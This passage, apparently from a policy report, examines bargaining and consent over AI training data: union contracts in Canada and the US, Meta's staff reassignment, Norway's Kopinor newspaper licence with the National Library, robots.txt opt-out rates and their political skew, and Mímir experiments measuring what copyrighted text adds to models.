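The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, think privacy law is poorly suited to much of this, because a system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. They also think consultation often comes too late, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed cannot influence its design. They want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee information about systems and the data they use, and they want collective bargaining to cover the design and introduction of systems.

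Employers tend to worry that consulting workers would slow them down. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation improved job quality without losing the productivity gains from the technology.

If the result holds elsewhere, an employer has little reason to refuse to discuss an AI tool with the people who will use it. But the result comes from only three firms, in a country where managers are used to consulting staff. Consultation also leaves the final decision with the employer, so the OECD's result doesn't show how much a veto would harm the employer. A veto over training data could do a lot of harm if the data were as scarce as Wang and Zuckerberg thought Meta's was.

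### "Moving too fast" in British Columbia

Canadian unions have recently asked for little more than consultation, and employers have often refused. Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, describes talks at the British Columbia Institute of Technology that began in October 2025. The staff association, with 1,800 members, made three proposals:

- The contract's existing clause on technological change should mention AI and set principles to keep its adoption from harming employees.
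- A joint committee should discuss the technology.
- The institute should disclose any AI surveillance or tracking tools, and a human should review AI decisions on hiring and discipline.

The institute refused all three. Its vice-president for people, Chris Hudson, said AI was changing too quickly for the two sides to agree on wording, and that the institute already had its own AI council. The union found this unconvincing but did not want to hold up a settlement over it, and members ratified a contract without AI terms in May 2026. The province's teachers asked only for a committee, but their representative said the employer was "not even willing to discuss it".

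The speed of technological change is a fair objection to a detailed list of permitted tools, which could be out of date within a year, but a poor one to a committee, which exists to deal with changes that nobody foresaw when they signed the contract. The Hollywood studios made a similar argument when they called payment for training licences premature. If an employer refuses to bargain until the technology is in use, it will already have made most of the decisions alone.

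IATSE Local 891, which represents about 10,000 film artists and technicians in the same province, already has such wording in its contract. The contract defines machine learning and generative AI, requires the employer to consult the union before deploying an AI tool, and protects workers from liability if a tool they were told to use breaches copyright. Much of this language comes from American contracts of 2023. The union's Crystal Braunwarth says that it "holds up" but "definitely needs a revamp".

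### Arbitration in Ontario

In Ontario, OPSEU, a union of more than 200,000 public-sector workers, says it is raising AI at almost every bargaining table. CUPE, which represents nearly 310,000 workers in the province, wants to bar employers from using biometric data and emotion recognition, and to keep AI out of discipline and dismissal. In its 2025 bargaining guide, CUPE argues that no single AI clause can protect workers, so local unions should review the whole contract and add protections over several rounds of bargaining.

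In August 2026, an arbitration board rejected OPSEU's demand that 57 hospitals notify the union whenever they expected to use AI. The case covered 14,000 staff in 65 bargaining units, and AI was one of about 20 non-wage issues. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), the board found that the contract's article on technological change was already broad enough to cover AI-related changes.

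OPSEU can now quote the ruling against any hospital that claims the old article does not apply to AI, so the defeat is smaller than it looks. But clauses on technological change usually cover how new equipment affects jobs. A hospital that let a supplier train a model on its technicians' work might not change anyone's job for years, and could argue that it had nothing to report.

Hospital workers in Ontario cannot legally strike, so an arbitration board settles their contracts. Arbitrators generally try to reproduce what the two sides would have agreed to in free bargaining, so they are reluctant to introduce terms that few other unions have won. Each employer that refuses to include AI terms in a contract therefore makes it a little harder for an arbitrator to include them in the next one.

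### Rewriting reporters' articles

Journalists at McClatchy, the American newspaper chain that owns the Miami Herald and the Sacramento Bee, have made a tool that rewrites reporters' articles an issue in their campaign for new contracts. The tool automates part of a journalist's job using the journalist's own articles. But a model can rewrite an article without being trained on it, so a clause requiring consent for training would not necessarily prevent the tool's use.

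McClatchy also owns its staff's articles, so copyright gives the staff no veto. They have a better argument over the use of their names, because many American newspaper contracts let reporters withhold their bylines, and a reporter can reasonably object to signing sentences she did not write. As with actors and replicas, her control extends only to what identifies her. Withholding a byline does not stop the company from publishing the rewritten article or from deciding later that it needs fewer reporters.

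### Is a promise against replacement enough?

Some unions have concentrated on protecting jobs. In a 2026 memorandum, Eastern Illinois University promised not to lay off union staff because of generative AI. The promise is firm and applies however the AI was trained. But the union would have to show that AI was the real reason for a layoff, and a university that is short of money can nearly always give another.

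An employer can also cut jobs without laying anyone off. The University of Toronto planned to save $20 million by not replacing people who left. If a department of 40 loses five people a year and replaces none of them, it will halve in four years without triggering any clause against layoffs. Over 6,100 of the university's staff came close to striking over job security this autumn. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that they won more job protections and a letter of intent on AI. The letter recognises a need to protect employee data and to have humans review employment decisions, but it does not ban any use outright.

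A reassignment at Meta was close to a test of whether job security makes up for having no choice about helping to automate the work. In May, the company began moving staff into a new team of around 2,000 people, which would use the recordings to build AI tools. The Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026) reports that those who joined would be safe from the layoffs and that joining was not optional.

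Many Meta employees disliked being reassigned to AI work. Staff called the reassignment "the draft", and one asked in an internal chat to switch places with someone who was being laid off. By late June Meta had reversed the wider reassignment of thousands of employees, telling them it would "defer to each individual's choice", according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026).

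This is suggestive but not conclusive. The people who complained may not have been typical, and a joke in a chat doesn't show that someone would resign. They were also objecting to the work itself, which some described as data labelling, a job Meta usually fills through contractors. Meta offered safety from one round of layoffs, with more cuts expected later in the year, while a union contract would have lasted for years and given staff a way to enforce it. Employees without such a contract have few alternatives. When 26 Meta workers claimed that the company had used AI to target them for layoffs, a federal judge indicated that he would not immediately block most of the dismissals, according to Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*.

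A strong promise against replacement probably protects a worker's income better than a right to withhold data. A lone Meta engineer who refused the recording would have been no better protected than the court reporter who withholds articles. A good job-security clause would protect the engineer regardless of which data Meta used.

But the promise gives an employee no influence over what the model learns from her or what Meta does with it. If she objects to building a particular system, keeping her salary doesn't resolve that objection. The promise also protects only the people who received it. Meta could sell an agent trained on its staff to an insurance company whose clerks never saw the petition and have no such promise.

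## A national collective licence: the Norwegian agreement of 2025

A single contract sets the terms on which the National Library of Norway, a state institution, may train language models on the country's newspapers. The library signed it on 19 December 2025 with Kopinor, a collecting society for authors and publishers. Unlike most AI licences, the contract is public, and Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* sets out all 24 sections.

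The library could obtain the newspapers' text without their help because it collects and preserves what Norwegians publish. Brygfjeld's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* reports that it had already digitised nearly all the country's books and a large part of its printed newspapers. But it lacked permission to train on recent text, which had proved valuable in the Mímir experiment of 2024. The newspapers' bargaining power therefore came more from the government's wish for models that respected copyright than from their ability to withhold their archives.

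The library pays NOK 45 million a year (about €4 million), adjusted for inflation. That is a lot for a project of this size. Brygfjeld writes that parliament initially allocated NOK 40 million for organisation and computing.

### Who agreed, and to what

Kopinor signed the contract on behalf of the members of 23 organisations, including the Norwegian Union of Journalists and several authors' unions, but also associations of publishers, composers and photographers. The contract covers only newspaper text and excludes photographs, sound, magazines and the trade press, so most of these members have little at stake in it.

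Kopinor's annual report, *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), records that the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL), which represents the newspapers' owners, negotiated the agreement and would administer it. The journalists' union has a seat on Kopinor's board but did not lead the talks.

The clause on which articles the library may use is badly worded. Section 2 covers text published in Norway "up to one year from the date of publication", which could mean articles in their first year. Both parties instead read it as requiring a one-year wait, but they measure the wait differently. Kopinor explains on its website that the text must be more than a year old. The National Library of Norway counts back one year from a model's release, so the cutoff moves forward with each new model. Under the library's reading, it could train on a seven-month-old article if it released the model six months later.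 Under Kopinor's, the article would be too new. The difference hasn't mattered so far, because the models released in 2026 use a cutoff of 1 January 2025. The one-year wait presumably protects the recent news that readers pay for.

The library chooses which newspapers to use and may share the finished models free of charge, including with companies. It may not pass on the articles or train specialised models that deliver news. The National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026), which governs the shared models, forbids users from deliberately extracting the training text. Clause 4(d) also bars services whose main purpose is to summarise or replace the licensed newspapers. The library will warn users who break these rules and then withdraw their licence.

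These limits protect a newspaper's readership better than they protect its reporters' jobs. They don't stop a newspaper from using a general model to do work that a journalist used to do, and participating publishers are exempt from clause 4(d). The library used its first licensed material to train its models to write headlines and opening paragraphs, which is newsroom work.

### People who belong to no organisation

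A newspaper archive also contains letters from readers, columns by politicians and articles by occasional freelancers, and many of these writers belong to none of the 23 organisations. Section 3 would extend the licence to them, but only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as representative in the field the agreement covers. According to the government portal Altinn, an applicant must document that it represents enough rightsholders in the field, for example by showing their authorisations.

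It is unclear whether Kopinor has this approval. Its annual report describes it as approved to trigger extended collective licences, but Kopinor also runs such a licence for digitised books, so the approval may not cover AI training. The two parties evidently saw a risk, because under section 20 they share the cost equally if outsiders make claims and the law turns out not to extend the licence to this use.

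Denmark moved faster on this point. Its culture ministry approved the country's first extended collective licence for data mining and the use of works in AI tools on 8 December 2025, according to Foged (2026), *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*.

### Leaving, and what stays behind

Rightsholders can opt their works out under section 16, before the agreement starts or at any time afterwards. They can also list individual articles for removal, for reasons such as privacy or defamation, and the library must remove the listed items from its collection every three months. The opt-out applies only to future training.

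Section 16 gives the right to "affected rightsholders", which could include a reporter who has kept some rights in her articles. But section 2 describes the exclusions as judgements made by MBL's members, the publishers. A reporter who objects might therefore have to persuade her employer to act for her. The agreement leaves the parties to work out the detailed procedure.

Either side can end the whole agreement from January 2028 by giving notice by the end of September 2027, but models that the library has already trained and shared would stay in use. The licence for them has no time limit, so a newspaper that left in 2027 would remain part of the 2026 models for as long as anyone kept a copy. The newspaper would also lose its exemption from clause 4(d).

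An excluded article could even influence new models if the library built them on top of an old model trained on it, despite having deleted the article from its collection. The agreement doesn't clearly address this case.

### When one group's exit threatens the whole agreement

Each newspaper can leave freely, but some departures may end the agreement for the others. Section 19 lets either party terminate immediately, or ask for new terms and a new fee, if material assumptions behind the agreement change. For the library, one such assumption is that the text left after exclusions is representative in volume, language, genre and time period.

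Suppose three newspaper groups supply 1,000 million words. Groups A and B supply 450 million each, nearly all in Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian, and only 5 million each in Nynorsk, the other form. Group C, which publishes local papers in the west, supplies only 100 million words, but 80 million of them are in Nynorsk. Nynorsk therefore makes up 9% of the total.

If C leaves, the collection shrinks by only a tenth, but its Nynorsk falls from 90 million words to 10 million, about 1% of what remains. The library could then argue that the text no longer represents the written language and ask to pay less. If A instead withdraws 100 million words of ordinary Bokmål, the collection shrinks by the same amount, but the share of Nynorsk rises slightly and the library has a much weaker case.

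C therefore has more bargaining power than its size suggests, mostly over the other publishers. The NOK 45 million is a lump sum. If the groups divide it by number of words, A receives about NOK 20 million while C stays, and NOK 22.5 million if C leaves and the fee stays the same. But if the library terminates the agreement, A gets nothing, so A has good reason to offer C a larger share to stay, which is a mild version of the holdout problem.

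It is hard to judge how strong the threat would be in practice, because section 19 gives no threshold and doesn't define the population that the text should represent. If the parties disagreed and talks failed, three arbitrators would decide. The library can also make up for missing Nynorsk by repeating the Nynorsk text it has. According to word counts in NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, the documentation for a model that the library's AI laboratory released in August 2026, Nynorsk was about 4% of the Norwegian text at first and 31% after the library had repeated it ten times. Perhaps 10% to 15% of Norwegians use Nynorsk, so neither figure matches the population. Repetition also adds no new facts, so a model would still have little information about the towns that C's papers covered.

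The licensed newspapers help even less with the Sámi languages, although the agreement's preamble promises models based on both Norwegian and Sámi language and culture. According to the documentation, only about 82,000 of the 3.5 billion newspaper words, before repetition, are in Sámi languages. Nearly all the Sámi text came from other sources.

All four criteria in section 19 concern texts rather than opinions. Suppose the most conservative papers in groups A and B withdrew 50 million words that otherwise resembled the rest in language, genre and date. The collection would be 5% smaller and still meet every criterion, but it would have lost much of one side of the country's political arguments. In this report's terms, section 19 protects a form of corpus representativeness but does not directly protect opinion representativeness. Section 5 allows post-training to "avoid bias" in general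 models, but the agreement doesn't define bias or give journalists a say in correcting it.

### What the released models are made of

The library released Borealis, its first models under the agreement, on 26 May 2026. They come in five sizes, all based on Google's Gemma 3 models (National Library of Norway, 2026). The full versions used about 10,000 tasks derived from newspapers, while parallel "open" versions used none. The full versions scored slightly better on some measures, but the library expected larger differences only after pretraining on the newspapers.

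On 10 August, the library launched models trained on newspaper text in both pretraining and post-training. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reports that the government had funded the newspapers' compensation and that two ministers attended the launch.

The library made the preview model released later that month by training a version of Google's Gemma 4 on a further 47.6 billion words. Licensed newspapers supplied 6.4 billion of these, or 13%. About three quarters came from three large collections of web pages and PDFs, which the newspaper agreement does not cover.

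The agreement doesn't cover Google's own training either. Section 11 limits it to what the library does with the licensed text and leaves out anything a borrowed base model learned earlier, which was nearly everything for the first Borealis models. NbAiLab's *borealis-1b* estimates that the library's training used about 0.015% as much computation as Google had spent on the largest Gemma 3 model. Nygård-Hansen (2026), in *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles*, calls the August models an important step towards Norwegian control of AI, but far from real digital sovereignty. Consent was similarly limited, because Norwegian publishers and unions authorised a late addition to the model but had no say over Google's earlier training.

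The newspapers probably had little effect on the models' values. The library started from versions of Gemma that Google had already trained to follow instructions, so the models already reflected Google's choices about how to handle contested questions. For the May models, the library then wrote instructions for good behaviour and trained each model to act as though they were always in its prompt, a method called prompt baking. It applied the result at a quarter of full strength to keep the models useful. Google and a few library staff made the choices that matter most for values, and the agreement gives the journalists' union no role in them.

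### How the money reaches journalists

Kopinor paid out the first NOK 45 million in September 2026, part of a record NOK 263 million for Norwegian rightsholders, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*. In November MBL and the journalists' union presented a deal on the journalists' share. Journalists who write for the newspapers covered would be paid up to about NOK 10,000 each (roughly €900) before Christmas, according to Greger (2026) in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*. The agreement that publishers negotiated therefore led to payments for reporters, as Le Monde's does, but only after a second negotiation with their union.

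Journalists do not usually receive copyright fees of this kind in cash. Norsk Journalistlag received NOK 31.6 million in copyright fees in 2025 and spent most of it on shared purposes such as courses, conferences and legal help, according to its *Åpenhetsrapport 2025* (2026). The union normally can't tell whose articles people have copied. Its rules require it to use that information when it exists, and to treat members and non-members alike.

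AI training may make individual payment easier, because Kopinor is to receive information about the dataset's contents under section 21. If the articles carry bylines, future payments could be based on the number of words each journalist contributed. That would be more precise but not obviously fairer, since a reporter who spent a year on one investigation would earn less than a colleague who wrote five short items a day.

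The funding depends on the state. According to its annual report, Kopinor had also agreed with the library on terms for using books. But in October 2026, Kopinor accused the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, of abruptly stopping the government's most important AI project for the Norwegian language (*Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!*, 2026). The newspapers have some protection because neither side can end their agreement by ordinary notice before 2028, but book authors have none until someone signs and funds a contract.

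### The Dutch and British versions

The Dutch project GPT-NL avoids the problem of building on another developer's model. The research organisation TNO, the computing cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute set out to train their own from scratch on lawfully obtained text. In 2025 the Dutch news publishers' association and the news agency ANP agreed to contribute their archives in return for a share of the model's licensing income. Consent therefore covers much more of what the model learns than it does in Norway. The payment is riskier, though, because the Dutch publishers will earn little unless GPT-NL finds paying customers, while Norwegian publishers receive their fee even if nobody uses Borealis. Many organisations may prefer a stronger foreign model, particularly if it is free.

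In April 2025, Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced that it was working with the societies that represent authors and publishers to develop a collective licence for training generative AI. It intended the licence mainly for rightsholders too small to negotiate with developers themselves. The British plan would offer published text to developers in general, rather than to one library as in the Norwegian agreement. But Kopinor had a buyer with public money and a political reason to pay, whereas the British agency has to find developers who would rather buy a licence than rely on text they can get elsewhere.

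## Which websites refuse AI training, and who decides for them

A Norwegian publisher can leave the newspaper licence through a procedure in its contract. Most website owners have no such contract, so those who object to AI training usually add a few lines to a text file called robots.txt. Anyone can read these files, so researchers can count refusals across millions of sites. Refusal is rare on ordinary sites but common on news sites, and the people who did the work have seldom made the decision.

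### How robots.txt works

Each site's robots.txt file sits at a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt. Engineers devised the format in the mid-1990s, partly to keep crawlers from overloading servers. Each rule names a crawler and lists the pages it may or may not fetch, though compliance is voluntary. A newspaper might allow Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine, and block GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI.

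Because the rules work by name, a site owner has to know which crawlers exist. OpenAI has one for training, another for search, and a third that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. Many developers also train on the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose crawler is CCBot. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that of the sites that barred at least one of the AI organisations it tracked, 91.5% barred OpenAI but only 52.2% barred Meta, probably because owners hadn't heard of Meta's crawler. It also found that 4.5% of sites barred crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognise but left its real crawler unblocked.

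In October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a single entry that website owners could use to refuse training by every participating company, instead of keeping a long list of names. Training would still be allowed unless they objected. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, Anthropic is adopting the entry now, OpenAI plans to within months, and Google will follow in 2027. Microsoft supports it too, but Meta has made no commitment. The entry doesn't cover retrieval, and the companies haven't promised to stop buying text from other scrapers or using Common Crawl.

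Owners can object in other ways, and *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news publishing standards body IPTC, recommends thirteen techniques. Few owners use most of them, with the main exception of terms of service. Longpre and colleagues estimated that terms restricting crawling or AI covered about 45% of the text in one large collection, while robots.txt restricted only about 5%. Most crawlers ignore such terms, but the terms suggest that robots.txt understates how many large sites object.

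### Large sites and ordinary ones

Longpre and colleagues audited the sites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of web text that developers use for pretraining. They compared the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text with a random sample of domains found in all three collections. They counted a site as restrictive if it completely barred at least one organisation on a list that included AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. In April 2024, 26.5% of the 2,000 domains were restrictive, compared with 3.4% of the random sample.

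In the year to April 2024, the share of text from the largest domains that robots.txt restricted rose from less than 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the collection. News sites contributed most to the rise, with nearly 45% of their text restricted.

Large sites still block AI crawlers more often than small ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites barred GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the top million. Popular sites have more to protect, and AI crawlers send them few visitors in return. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

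Refusal is much rarer still among ordinary sites. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled 3.4 million working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

These rates are probably too low, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl. An owner who bars CCBot keeps the site out of Common Crawl's archive, and so usually off the list. To measure the error, Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. Of the working sites among them, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of Slovak refusals.

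Even with that correction, more than 95% of Slovak sites have no stated objection. Some owners may be happy for developers to use their pages or want to appear in AI search results, while others may never have heard of robots.txt.

### Delegated consent

The Czech opt-out rate is more than five times the German one, mostly because of Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for Czech and Slovak retailers. In August or September 2026, it added a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search and refuses AI training. Shopkeepers can change the setting, but few do. Lawenda calculates that the Czech rate would be 0.84% without Shoptet's template.

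Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a consent signal that a platform or other intermediary sets for its users. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list and 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Many of the remaining files looked like the output of a plugin or other software, so site owners may not have written those either.

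Defaults have a very large effect on whether sites refuse AI training, because most customers leave them unchanged. When a vendor refuses training by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% when customers have to turn it on themselves. A platform that sends no signal leaves all its customers' sites open to training, including those of people who would prefer to refuse.

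Not every Shoptet shop should be counted as an objection to AI training, because owners who have left the setting alone may not know it exists. About 1% of these shops have chosen to permit all uses, so owners can change it. The German ruling on the image agency's reservation doesn't resolve whether the other shops count as objecting, because the agency was acting under a contract with the photographer.

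*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists. Over 97% wanted some way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The sample was probably more worried about AI than most artists are, because the researchers recruited through artists' own networks and more than half of the respondents already used software that disguises their images from AI models.

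Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that most artists used hosting companies that didn't let them edit the file. Carbonmade blocked AI crawlers for all its customers, while ArtStation blocked them for none. Squarespace offered a setting to block them, and 17% of the artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. In Lawenda's five countries, only 0.19% of Squarespace sites had done so, so artists seem far more likely than other site owners to look for the setting.

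### Reputable news and misinformation

Websites that check their facts refuse AI training much more often than those that don't, so developers lose a larger share of fact-checked text than of other text.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) took its lists of sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy and political bias. It classed 3,369 sites as reputable if they had high ratings for factual reporting and credibility, and were pro-science, close to the political centre or only moderately to one side of it. The 710 misinformation sites had low ratings on both measures and carried a label such as "Conspiracy-Pseudoscience". Strongly partisan outlets with accurate reporting fell into neither group.

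The researchers then checked each site's robots.txt file for rules on 63 AI crawlers. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites that had a file completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Popularity doesn't fully explain the gap, since ten of the 14 most visited misinformation sites that the researchers could reach didn't completely bar any AI crawler.

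Besides using robots.txt, a site can keep crawlers out by having its server refuse to send pages to any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. Under an older Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. So what a crawler can collect may differ less between the two groups than their robots.txt rules do. Hosting or security companies probably set some of these blocks too, since they can install them for all their customers. Liu and colleagues found that the web host Weebly blocked ClaudeBot in this way.

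Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared sites by political leaning, using ratings from the same organisation. Among neutral outlets, 58.0% barred GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. They then classified sites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the content. On this measure, 18.5% of sites with a mixed audience barred GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly Democratic sites and 7.0% of strongly Republican ones. The difference between left and right therefore depends heavily on the measure, but on both measures partisan sites refuse less often than sites in the middle.

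Liu and colleagues found 79 popular sites with a rule that explicitly allowed OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. Some belonged to publishers that had licensing deals with OpenAI. Others were shops and right-wing misinformation sites, whose owners may hope to influence what chatbots tell people.

### What refusal does to a collection

A simple calculation shows how uneven refusal can change a collection. Suppose a developer has 100 million words of news, with 70 million from reputable sites and 30 million from misinformation sites. (This split is invented.) The developer then removes every site that bars any AI crawler. If refusing sites have an average amount of text, it loses 60% of the reputable words and 9.1% of the others:

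| | Before | After | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputable** | 70 million | 28.0 million | 51% |
| **Misinformation** | 30 million | 27.3 million | 49% |

More generally, if a fraction *a* of the reputable text and a fraction *b* of the misinformation disappear, the ratio of reputable text to misinformation is multiplied by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), which here is 0.4/0.909, or 0.44. The ratio falls by more than half whatever the original split, but the change in each share depends heavily on that split. If misinformation made up 5% of the collection rather than 30%, the reputable share would fall only from 95% to 89%.

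The example also overstates the real effect in other ways. The 60% figure counts every site that bars at least one of the 63 crawlers, but a developer that follows only the rules for its own crawler loses fewer sites. In May 2025, 52.5% of reputable sites and 4.8% of misinformation sites barred GPTBot, which would leave the example's collection 54% reputable. News is also only part of what developers train on. It made up roughly 12% to 23% of the text in the three collections that Longpre and colleagues audited. Developers can filter out sites they consider unreliable, and they may still have copies made before the refusals began. But large publishers refuse more often than small ones, so a count of sites may understate how much reputable text is missing.

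Actual collections have changed in the expected direction, but less dramatically. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a large public collection drawn from Common Crawl, and found that the share of text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. These shares presumably cover only sites with a political score. They don't claim that refusals caused the rise, though the timing is consistent with it, since partisan and balanced sites barred CCBot at about the same rate in September 2022. The size of the shift is uncertain because the paper also reports much larger increases for a slightly different comparison. They also tested the collection's educational quality and found a small improvement.

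If the shift is real, a developer that respects every site owner's refusal will have a less representative corpus, with too little of the mainstream news that many people read. It could correct this by giving more weight to the mainstream sites that remain, as the Norwegian library did with Nynorsk, but it would then rely more heavily on the publishers that hadn't refused.

### Whether crawlers obey

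The files work only if companies respect them, and the evidence on that is mixed. Liu and colleagues set up their own sites to see which crawlers followed the rules. The training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did, while ByteDance's did not. Most of the crawlers that fetch pages for chatbot users also ignored the rules. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 130 crawlers on their university's websites over 40 days. Crawlers were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and those used for AI search rarely checked the file.

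Abu-Fadel recently reported that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to some 50 publishers' properties in 30 days, and that only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. This low percentage doesn't show whether the crawlers comply, because a crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages under the same rules. It also amounts to 1.5 million requests, or around 1,000 a day for each property.

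A page can also end up in training data even if its site has refused AI training. Someone may repost it, or a chatbot may fetch it for a user and the developer may later train on the conversation. Some owners therefore block crawlers at the network level, which is harder to get around. These blocks don't appear in robots.txt, so Lawenda's figures don't include them.

### The publisher's refusal and the reporter's

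In May 2026 Dow Jones, the News Corp company that publishes the Wall Street Journal, barred all crawlers it had not specifically approved from its consumer news sites. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the Journal's approved list has more than 60 names, including three OpenAI crawlers covered by News Corp's licence. A Dow Jones executive said the change signals to others that they must "negotiate and partner directly with us". So the company objects only to developers training AI on its work for free.

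Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues followed dropped their rules against GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licences with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast, which owns the New Yorker and Vogue. Stack Overflow also dropped its rule. The volunteers who answer programming questions there had no vote on the change, even if they had welcomed the block in 2023.

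The court reporter is in the same position at her newspaper. Even on her old blog, she could set the rules only if her hosting company let her edit the blog's robots.txt file. OpenAI has called robots.txt an "incomplete solution" because many creators don't control the sites where their work appears.

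## Experiments that train models with and without withheld work

To find out whether websites' refusals to allow AI training change the finished model, researchers need to train at least two models, with and without the withheld text, and give them all the same tests. Counting the websites that refuse can't show this. A few teams have run such experiments, but they mostly measured how well the models performed, so there is much better evidence on whether refusals make a model less capable than on whether they change its values.

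### Protected books and newspapers in Norway

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers told their government that they were worried about AI training on their material and wanted compensation. The culture ministry asked the National Library to measure what the material contributed. The resulting project, Mímir, preceded the licence that Kopinor signed in 2025. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the library and two universities trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

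The team built two datasets. The base set had 40 billion words of web pages, code, official reports, older books and newspapers that the library believed it could share. The extended set had 82 billion words, including 18 billion from protected books and 9 billion from protected newspapers. To keep the balance of languages the same in both sets, the team also added about 15 billion words of web text, code and other unprotected material, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the protected work.

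The team trained one model from scratch on each dataset, and two more by starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model from the French company Mistral. It then gave the from-scratch base model extra training on nine different selections of protected text. Finally, it tuned the first four models on nearly 5,000 instructions with good answers. All the models took 28 tests of Norwegian, covering skills such as translation, summarising and factual knowledge. The main results, compared with the from-scratch base model, were:

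| Protected text added | Change in total score |
|---|---|
| All of it (the extended set) | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Training on newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain, although newspapers made up only a third of the protected text. Higher scores for translation and for Norwegian grammar and usage accounted for more than the entire improvement, while scores on four other skills fell. The newspaper model had also trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model. No model had the same extra training on unprotected text, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the newspapers themselves. The fiction model had just as much extra training and did worse, so extra training doesn't always raise scores.

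The result for fiction is a poor measure of what novels are worth to a developer, because few of the tests measure good storytelling. Fiction did make the model's writing more varied. But if the government had based compensation on these scores, the amount owed to novelists would have been negative.

### Why the advantage shrank

The gain from protected text nearly disappeared in models that had another source of training. These percentages, calculated from the published scores, compare each extended model with its base counterpart:

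| | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained from scratch** | +6.7% | +2.9% |
| **Started from Mistral 7B** | +0.6% | +0.1% |

de la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gain in the Mistral models. Mistral had already trained on a great deal of text, so more text of any kind may have added little. It may also have trained on material similar to the Norwegian books and newspapers, but nobody outside the company could check, because it hadn't disclosed its training data. Instruction tuning probably narrowed the gap because it taught both models some of the same skills directly.

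This matters for the Norwegian licence because the library built its later models on Google's Gemma rather than from scratch. Mímir suggests that training on newspapers would barely improve such models' scores on tests like these, though newspapers could still supply recent facts that the tests don't cover.

After the team shared its results, some rightsholders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that had let the library include their newspapers in the base set, so the team could not publish the original models. The team removed the affected newspapers, about a billion words, and trained replacement models both from scratch and from Mistral. The replacements performed about as well as the originals.

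The rightsholders had withdrawn only about 2.5% of the base set, though this was probably close to a third of its newspaper text. They could delay the release and make the team pay for more training, but they couldn't make the model noticeably worse. Their power came more from their legal right to stop publication than from the value of their text.

### Pages whose owners opted out

Mímir tested material that publishers controlled, whether or not they had refused AI training. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested refusals directly. They defined the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between two models that are identical except that one trained without the pages whose owners had opted out:

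gap = score with all pages − score with permitted pages only.

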